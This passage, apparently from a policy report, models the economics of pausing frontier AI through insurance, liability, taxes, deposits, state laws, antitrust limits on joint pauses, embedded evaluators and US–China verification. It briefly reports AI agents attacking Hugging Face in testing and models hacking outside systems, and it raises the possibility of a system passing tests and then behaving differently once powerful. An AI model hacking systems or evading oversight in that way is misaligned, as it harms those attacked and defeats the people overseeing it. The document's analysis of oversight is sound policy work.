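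Governments could instead require developers to insure against the harm they cannot pay for. Suppose the firm had to hold $5 trillion of cover on top of its own assets, and an insurer charged a premium equal to the expected payout. Continuing at a 5% probability of catastrophe would cost the firm $250 billion in premiums, more than the $200 billion cost of pausing. Its threshold for pausing would be 0.2 / (1.75 + 5), or 3%. Cover of $18.25 trillion would lower the threshold to 1%.

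This works only if the premium rises with the danger. If the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one and charges both the same, neither saves anything by pausing. Insurance could then make matters worse, because if the policy also paid the damages that the firm would otherwise pay itself, the firm would lose only its reputation in a catastrophe, and its threshold would go back up to 67%. Insurers deal with this by inspecting their customers and making them pay part of any loss.

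Insurers must also be willing to sell the cover. In *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its current policies may be insufficient and that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to provide enough cover.

Developers have already had trouble insuring much smaller sums. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The $5 trillion of cover in the example is more than 3,000 times as large. Anthropic has also given some unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, but in practice its assets limit what it can pay. In 2025, according to the Financial Times report that Econofact cites, OpenAI could not buy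 enough cover for the lawsuits it might face over emerging AI risks. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, but that would not increase their total assets.

Econofact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict losses. Many losses may also occur at once, because one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses, whereas most of a fire insurer's customers are unlikely to lose their houses on the same night. Many insurers are responding with standard clauses that exclude AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that state and federal officials act before these exclusions become entrenched. It also proposes that governments license independent organisations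 to verify AI systems, so that insurers can use evidence to price the risk.

If a government required developers to buy more insurance than anyone would sell, the requirement would amount to a ban. A developer that could not buy a required $5 trillion of insurance would have to stop, however small the probability of catastrophe. Insurers also refuse risks they cannot measure, so their refusal would not show that the danger was above the social threshold.

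Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance, and Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 to help a private nuclear industry develop anyway. Reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute to a shared fund. The act also caps the industry's total liability. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop on this model for AI losses that are too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover.

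Pooling can compensate victims without giving the responsible firm much reason to be careful. If five developers each had to pay up to $0.3 trillion after a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it, the responsible firm would lose $0.6 trillion, including reputational damage, and its threshold would be 33%. Victims would receive $1.5 trillion, hardly more than they could have taken from that firm alone. A better design would make the responsible firm pay everything it had before the others contributed. Its threshold would stay at 11.4%, victims would receive more, and the other four would have a financial reason to watch how carefully it worked.

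The nuclear precedent is also weak evidence that pooled insurance restrains an industry. American reactors need a government licence, so regulators can require safety measures that the liability cap gives operators too little reason to take. An AI backstop without licensing would lack that safeguard. If taxpayers paid for losses above the pool, the developer would also pass some of its externalised loss to them, unless the government charged a premium that rose with the danger.

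### Charges and permissions

A government can also use a corrective tax, which makes a company pay for the damage its decisions cause other people. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues compare two such taxes for AI. A tax charged after the harm has happened has the same defect as liability, because developers ignore damage beyond what they can pay. A tax equal to the harm society expects avoids this defect if it is charged before anything goes wrong.

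In the running example, a 5% probability of catastrophe means an expected loss of about $4.9 trillion for everyone except the developer. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could not pay a tax equal to that loss, so it would pause. At a probability of 0.1%, the tax would be about $98 billion and the firm would carry on. It would stop at 0.2%, where the tax plus its own expected loss equals the $0.2 trillion cost of pausing. That is a fifth of society's threshold, because the tax makes the firm count everyone's loss while other people still receive most of the benefits of carrying on. A tax alone would therefore make this firm too cautious. This problem does not arise in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, where the developer captures the full value of its algorithm.

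Guerreiro and colleagues find a different obstacle. The right tax depends on the developer's private beliefs. A developer that shares in the harm already takes some of it into account, so the tax only has to cover the rest of the harm that society expects. A developer that believes its system is very dangerous therefore needs a smaller tax than one that believes its system is safe, which gives developers a reason to exaggerate their pessimism. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the taxes that would work are too complex to use in practice.

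Even without limited liability, a developer that is optimistic about the danger expects to pay little for damage. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax on actual damage therefore does not correct such a developer. If the firm in the example thinks a catastrophe is half as likely as everyone else does, its estimate of the expected bill is also half as large. A tax charged in advance can correct the decision to release a system widely, but it may lead the developer to test the system on too many people first.

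Guerreiro and colleagues propose testing followed by approval. A regulator decides whether a developer may release its algorithm at once or must try it on a limited number of people, and sets that number. After the trial, the regulator either allows full release or makes the developer withdraw the algorithm. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society. They compare it to pilot programmes for self-driving cars and to the regulatory sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up in 2015 for new financial products. More than 50 financial regulators have since copied the sandbox.

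Regulatory approval avoids the judgment-proof problem because it replaces the developer's threshold with the regulator's, and a refusal applies even to a company that couldn't pay for the damage it caused. But the result depends on the regulator's information and on whose losses it counts. A national regulator that counted only its own country's costs and losses would stop at the state's threshold for a joint pause, about 3%, rather than the world's 1%. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Callander and Li in which stronger competition makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from companies.

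The guarantee of a good outcome also applies only to an algorithm that already exists. In the 2024 version, the developer chooses how far to go beyond existing systems, which is the choice at issue in a pause, and testing and approval cannot ensure that it chooses the level that is best for society. The proposal also assumes that trials are safe enough to run and that a developer can withdraw the system afterwards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a regulator worried about loss of control would have to decide whether to give permission before training or internal use, not just before release.

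### Deposits and a shared prize

Tan's model of rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence leads to two more proposals. Each player deploys too early because the catastrophe would hurt it equally whether it led or followed. Tan would therefore impose an extra loss on the leader alone, or let the follower keep more of the prize. With a private liability K for an unsafe deployment, the value at which a player deploys to avoid coming second becomes

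V = (I + (1 − π) × K) / ((1 − 2S) × π)

where I, π and S are again the cost of deployment, the probability that the system is safe and the follower's share of the prize. On the invented figures used earlier for this model, players deploy at a value of $1 trillion without liability, while a planner who cared about both would wait for $6.6 trillion.

Tan's first condition is that the penalty K must be at least 2D, twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each player, because the planner counts both losses. If D is $25 trillion, a K of $50 trillion makes the leader wait until deployment is worth $6.6 trillion, as the planner would. A penalty of $1.75 trillion, the whole value of the developer in the running example, would raise that threshold only to about $1.2 trillion. Tan accepts that nobody could post 2D against a global catastrophe, and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that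 people would survive. Any penalty still makes the leader wait for a somewhat higher value.

No one could collect a penalty after an extinction, so Tan would make developers deposit the money before deployment, either with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit whether or not harm followed. The deposit could therefore be smaller than the penalty in Tan's formula, which assumes that the developer pays only if the system proves unsafe, a 10% chance in the example. If forfeiture were certain, a $5 trillion deposit would have the same effect as a $50 trillion penalty. Even $5 trillion is almost three times the developer's value, but a government could set a smaller deposit and refuse permission to anyone without a certificate, much as Guerreiro and colleagues propose.

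Tan argues that this kind of penalty would make extinction less likely even though nobody could enforce a claim afterwards. When deploying a system, a developer cannot tell whether a fault would cause a limited disaster or a total one, so a certificate that prevents the first should help to prevent the second. The argument is convincing if both disasters have the same cause, but weaker if a system could pass every test for ordinary faults and still behave differently once it had enough power.

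A leader that expected total dominance might still treat the lost deposit as a reasonable price. Tan's second condition deals with that motive by giving the follower a share of the prize of at least

S* = (1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

On the same figures, S* is 42%. At that level the suicide region disappears and players wait for $6.6 trillion, as the planner would. If D were ten times larger, S* would rise only to 49%, and it could never exceed 50%, but the required penalty would grow in proportion to the loss, from $50 trillion to $500 trillion. Sharing the prize is therefore much less sensitive than liability to errors in estimating the loss.

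One way to share AI profits is a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to redistribute them when they are very large. Tan takes the idea from O'Keefe and colleagues (2020). In the running example, $0.15 trillion of the developer's $0.2 trillion cost of pausing is profit that goes to its rivals. If the rivals had to return half of that profit, the developer's threshold under full liability would fall from 11.4% to 7.1%. If they had to return all of it, the threshold would fall to 2.9%, the same as without business stealing. Bankruptcy limits how far liability can raise l, but sharing profits can still lower c after that limit is reached.

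Someone would have to be able to enforce the agreement. A company or state that had gained control of every field could refuse to pay, so a windfall clause works worst for the victory that Tan's players most want. Courts could enforce a contract covering ordinary commercial gains, although competition authorities might object to rivals sharing profits. Tan's planner also counts only the two competitors' gains and losses. If the catastrophe cost the world $100 trillion, rather than the $50 trillion that the two would lose, the right share would be about 46% and the right penalty $100 trillion.

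Sharing too much would make both players wait too long, since neither would gain much by going first. Tan prefers that mistake because it would only delay the gains from AI, whereas ruin is permanent. But Bostrom emphasises in his calculations that people who died waiting for a cure would never receive those gains, so the case for sharing too much depends partly on how many people would die waiting.

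### What the law imposes now

American states have moved away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a failed California bill on frontier AI. Later bills put more weight on transparency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risk and require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on this approach, although the federal government has opposed their attempts to regulate frontier AI.

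US state fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York's bill originally proposed up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to CCIA, a technology industry association that criticised the size of the penalties. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. The table compares these maximums with Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

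| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, about $2 billion | 11 days |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports. Its largest fine for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage. Suppose a developer breaks a promise in its safety framework to pause when its models reach a certain ability. Pausing would cost $200 billion in the running example, so the state would have to fine the developer for 200,000 violations to match that cost. Even the EU's $2 billion fine would offset only 1% of the cost of pausing and lower the developer's threshold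 from 11.4% to 11.3%.

These laws may do more through the information they produce. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers in this way and the first to make them hire independent auditors every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Audits could give insurers some of the evidence they lack, and an auditor's finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could help victims who sue for negligence.

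The Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private suits and leave enforcement to the state attorney general, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. California's law also lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties, but it has no equally explicit bar on private suits, and it lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Another Illinois bill would have restricted ordinary negligence claims, which are separate from suits under these laws.

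That bill, SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". It defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, involving either chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or conduct by an AI system acting without meaningful human control that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would have qualified if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. They could also have qualified by accepting certain EU safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate their models.

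The bill would have removed liability for the most serious harms. A careless developer could have been liable if its AI system did $900 million of damage, but exempt if the system did $1 billion of damage in the same way and the developer met the bill's conditions. In the running example, the developer would again risk only its reputation, and its threshold would rise from 11.4% back to 67%. A developer that knew of a grave danger and released its model anyway might still have counted as reckless, so the protection would have been weakest for companies with high estimates of the risk, giving them a reason not to write those estimates down.

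OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026, while Anthropic opposed it and an Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). By mid-May, OpenAI had disavowed the bill's liability provision and joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315 (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). SB 3444 missed a series of committee deadlines, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Both companies ended up supporting a law with audits and small fines, which leaves ordinary liability in place but adds almost nothing to what a catastrophe would cost them.

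## Can agreements and public rules lower the price of pausing?

Raising legal penalties beyond everything a developer owns has no further effect on it. Agreements and public rules change the other two terms of the pause rule, c and e. If rivals stop at the same time, a company that pauses loses fewer customers, which lowers c. Their combined pauses also remove more of the danger than one company's pause would, which raises e.

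### What a joint pause is worth to the firm

In the running example, which uses invented figures, the firm would lose $0.2 trillion by pausing alone, three-quarters of it to rivals. If four equal companies lead the field and each contributes a quarter of the danger, the firm's threshold depends on how many of its rivals pause with it.

| Rivals that also pause | Firm's cost | Share of the danger removed | Firm's threshold |
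|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.2 trillion | A quarter | 46% |
| One | $0.15 trillion | Half | 17% |
| Two | $0.1 trillion | Three-quarters | 7.6% |
| All three | $0.05 trillion | All | 2.9% |

The firm's threshold falls from 46% to 2.9% with no change in liability. Keeping its customers would alone cut the threshold to a quarter of its original level, and so would removing the rest of the danger. Most of the gain comes from the first rival to join, so a deal between two companies is worth having even if the others refuse. The table's figures depend on the firm's losses shrinking in proportion to the number of rivals still selling, but a single holdout might win most of the customers. If the holdout won all of them, the threshold with two rivals pausing would be 15%.

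Even with a full joint pause, the firm's threshold is almost three times society's 1%, because the firm bears 5% of the cost of a worldwide pause but only 1.75% of the loss from a catastrophe. At a 2% probability of catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile for the world because it costs $1 trillion and averts an expected loss of $2 trillion. The firm's share of the cost is $50 billion, which exceeds the $35 billion expected loss it would avoid. Four companies negotiating among themselves would therefore reject the pause.

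### Whether competitors may agree to stop

A joint pause could also be illegal for American companies. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is the classic example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling products.

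The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Felstead thinks such a pause would also achieve little.
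- If the companies sign a formal agreement, the risk is greatest.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still reduces another company's output.

To work, a pause would need commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, and a prosecutor would use these same features to prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be a good defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might treat catastrophic risk more leniently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal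 officials decide not to.

This risk adds to c. If signing a joint pause gave the firm in the example a one-in-five chance of paying $0.3 trillion in damages, its expected cost would rise from $0.05 trillion to $0.11 trillion and its threshold from 2.9% to 6.3%.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. He is probably right about tests and outside evaluators, which do not restrict output. It is less clear whether limits on progress do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt "common limits" individually. If each company acts alone, this resembles the low-risk version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But the companies would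 have to choose the same limits, and talks to set them could look like the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids.

The federal government seems unlikely to sue over safety talks that it hosts. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, helps lead the White House's AI task force. Neither his role nor new guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department would protect the companies from lawsuits by states or private plaintiffs. The two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and new guidance could clarify when they would weigh a pause on its merits.

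A statute would largely solve the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind any American company that refused to sign an agreement. In June 2026, Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. He did not want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, because companies could use a loose one to hide ordinary collusion.

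### Limits on how fast AI can improve itself

A speed limit costs a company less than a pause because the company can keep training and selling models. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could make it much longer. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait, and that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments.

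In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that the voluntary 14-day wait is far too short. He assumes that nobody could stop AI after six more generations of models, so waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. On the same assumption, the legal proposal's waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

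Both totals assume that research stops during the wait. In practice, staff and older models would continue it, so the delay would be shorter. The delay would approach the full waiting period as companies relied more on their newest models for research. The rule would therefore slow progress most when self-improvement was strongest, which is also when companies would gain most by evading it. They could dispute whether a model was "significantly" more capable, or release several modest improvements that each fell below the threshold.

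A low-cost precaution is not always easier for a company to choose. A speed limit that cost a hundredth as much as a pause and removed a hundredth as much of the danger would have the same threshold. Häggström thinks companies should not decide this way. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

Early market evidence suggests that modest steps cost a company little. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, the delay to its next model's pretraining, and a pause in general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. An 8% rise would add $0.14 trillion to the value of the firm in the example, which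 loses $0.2 trillion by pausing alone. Investors may have expected the measures to be brief, or thought them a sensible response to the risk of an expensive accident. But *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets fell when leaders of four companies endorsed a slowdown in September. Investors seem to react differently to a few weeks' delay at one company than to a slowdown across the industry.

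#### Choosing what to measure

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it, and Pachocki suggests pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Amodei similarly proposes capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

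Neither plan requires an estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe. Both compare capability with safety, much like Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the danger depends on how far a company's capability is ahead of safety. This avoids the dispute over whether p is 1% or 25%, but people would still have to decide how much understanding is enough at each limit, and those who fear catastrophe most will want more.

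Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in response. He calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay below a limit on loss while making its models much better at AI research.

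### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that agrees to pause if others do needs to know whether the others have paused. Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, including office space, badges and laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and Altman has said OpenAI will follow.

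Monitoring reduces the cost of trusting a rival who cheats. Suppose the four companies agree to pause together, but the firm is unsure whether its rivals will comply. If the rivals secretly carry on and nobody notices, the firm loses $0.2 trillion and removes only a quarter of the danger. If evaluators discover the cheating after a tenth of the pause, the firm can restart after losing $0.02 trillion, with the danger unchanged.

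| Chance that rivals keep their word | Firm's threshold without detection | Firm's threshold with early detection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 3% |
| 75% | 6% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 11% | 4% |
| 25% | 21% | 6% |

On these figures, a company that expects its rivals to cheat half the time, but knows it would find out quickly, has the same threshold as one that is 90% sure its rivals will comply but would never find out if they cheated. Fast detection can therefore replace much of the trust that competitors lack. It must cover hidden models as well as released ones, because a company can build a lead before its customers see anything.

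Karpf doubts that evaluators would work without government force behind them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them the same as Anthropic's own staff, they would depend on the company, and if they earned a fifth as much as the staff, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, than to modern bank supervision.

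The evaluation organisation METR is the obvious candidate for an outside investigator. It investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Amodei drew on its findings when he argued for a slower pace, so outside investigators can produce embarrassing results. But Olson reports that industry sceptics point to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as a reason for competitors to reject it. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

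Whether Karpf's objection succeeds depends on whether the evaluators are supposed to protect the companies or the public. Competitors who prefer a joint pause to a race need information more than fines, because each can respond to cheating by restarting development. To provide it, the evaluators would have to report to the other companies, and those companies would have to believe them. Fines matter when every company wants to relax a limit that protects the public. No rival would then object, and evaluators who depended on the companies for access could do little more than publish a complaint.

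### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, applies checks of this kind across the industry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers. Each company should

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack other systems;
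2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

In December the companies set dates for these steps. By the end of the month, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance, according to the White House (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

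The accord barely changes any company's c or e for a pause, because it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Its value is in preparing for a joint pause, which would need auditors who already knew the companies' systems, and regular meetings where competitors could settle standards, which the accord also provides for. Because all six signed, none loses customers to another signatory by paying for controls. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the White House task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, which would help everyone estimate the danger.

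Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that his adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". Basu adds that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, a team that reports only to management is a weak safeguard, and much depends on whether the board committees act on what they hear.

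EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) gives one example of self-restraint and one of its failure. In 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on how to handle the risks of new DNA technology. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. AI companies are much closer to Boeing's position, since they compete for customers and investors as well as discoveries.

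### A hotline and a way to verify a pause

A joint pause matters even more between states. In the running example, the leading state's threshold is about 30% if it pauses alone and 3% if its rival pauses too. The United States and China have no agreement to slow down, but Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other.

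A hotline costs almost nothing and puts no limits on either side, but it could change each government's estimate of p. An accident that only Washington knows about gives Beijing no reason to slow down, whereas one that both know about might persuade each that the other is worried. Each side chooses what to report, though, and a government might not want to reveal that it had lost control of a system, or how capable the system was. Chinese officials have dismissed American warnings as fearmongering and might dismiss an American report too. They would probably find an accident in a Chinese laboratory more convincing.

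Verification could do much more. Suppose the state pauses without knowing whether its rival will follow, but can find out within the first tenth of the planned pause and restart if the rival has not paused. If the rival doesn't follow, the state would then lose $0.38 trillion instead of $3.8 trillion. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, early detection lowers the chance of the rival following that is needed to justify a pause from about 60% to 18%. Lifland's plan follows the same reasoning. He wants to pause early, partly to show China that America is serious, and to resume as slowly as possible if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

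#### What inspectors would look for

EconoTimes points out that governments have more control over AI than over most software because AI depends on advanced chips and large data centres. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments could record who buys advanced chips and inspect the sites that hold them. Counting chips would show how much AI a country could train, but not whether it was training any.

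Existing models would stay in use during a pause, so the chips would keep running and inspectors would have to distinguish serving customers from training a new model. A large pretraining run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while serving customers can be split among small groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore measure or limit the traffic between chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because much of it consists of running a model and grading its answers, which looks much like ordinary use. Small experiments on better methods would be even harder to detect, and they can make the next training run much more efficient once the pause ends.

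Inspections could also expose trade secrets or military work. A state that intended to comply might still refuse them for that reason, so a refusal would not prove cheating.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares a speed limit to treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other, because a country that slows from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

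The comparison works for c but not for verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but to enforce a waiting period they would have to know which model a company's researchers were using and for what. A complete halt to large training runs would have a higher c for both countries, but cheating would leave more physical evidence. The agreement with the lowest c for governments may therefore be one of the hardest to verify.

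### Does slowing together protect the leaders?

Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. EconoTimes adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep out smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones. A joint pause might also delay stricter laws, give the companies time to make money from their existing models, and provide a public excuse if progress slowed for other reasons.

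In the running example, a joint pause costs the firm $0.05 trillion in lost profit. If it also saved the firm $0.06 trillion in spending on competition, c would be negative, and the firm would gain from a pause even if AI posed no danger. Its threshold would fall from 46% to below zero, while society's is 1%. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of a pause that costs the leading companies nothing, since their support for it would not be evidence of danger.

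Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller companies could catch up while the leaders waited. This partly answers the objection, because the leaders would lose some of their lead by slowing down. But the tighter export controls he supports would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up.

Chinese models make it hard to protect the public without also protecting American companies from competition. Olson reports that Chinese start-ups make most of the best open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that some American businesses use them to save money. If these models remained available during an American pause, their developers would be the holdouts that win the customers, and the firm's threshold for pausing would rise again. If the government restricted the models, it would give the paused companies a captive market, and Olson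 suggests that many American businesses might revolt.

### Who sets the threshold, and who can overrule it

A promise and a law can contain the same waiting period or capability limit, but they differ in who chooses it and who can set it aside.

| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Each company, through its internal standards | The company's managers and board |
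| Agreement among companies | The signatories together | A signatory that leaves, or a court that finds the agreement illegal |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress and an expert agency | Congress, the courts, or a president who can replace the agency's leaders |
| Agreement between states | The governments that sign | Either government, by withdrawing |

Under either of the first two rules, the decision ultimately depends on the company's own threshold. In the example, that threshold is 46% while the three rivals carry on, and a board that answers mainly to shareholders has no financial reason to insist on a lower one. An agreement among companies could lower the threshold to 2.9%, but only while every signatory stayed in.

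A regulator that counted only American costs and losses, in money, would pause at about 3.2%, a slightly higher threshold than the companies would choose together. On these figures, the main advantage of a law is that no American company can opt out. The regulator's threshold falls far below the companies' only if the regulator also counts lives.

Amodei would give government or licensed testers the power to block internal training as well as releases, whereas the approval regime that Guerreiro and colleagues propose applies only to release. The agency could also lengthen the waiting period as evidence of danger grew, without new legislation. But an administration that considered the danger exaggerated could leave the period at its minimum. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, so this could happen soon after such a law passed.

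Amodei wants federal law to be a floor, so states could set stricter limits but not looser ones. If federal law were a ceiling, the federal threshold would apply everywhere, however high it was.

Someone would also have to choose the testers. Olson concludes that few people trust either the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside the industry, and reports that some figures with ties to Washington are considering starting their own evaluation organisations. If each company could choose and pay its own tester, the law would recreate the arrangement between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Funding the tests through a levy on all the companies and having the agency assign the testers would avoid that, although the testers might still hope to work for a developer later.

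Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who argues that the commission could enforce existing law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The companies would have no say in that threshold. But in the example, even if damages bankrupted the firm, its threshold for pausing alone would still be 46%.
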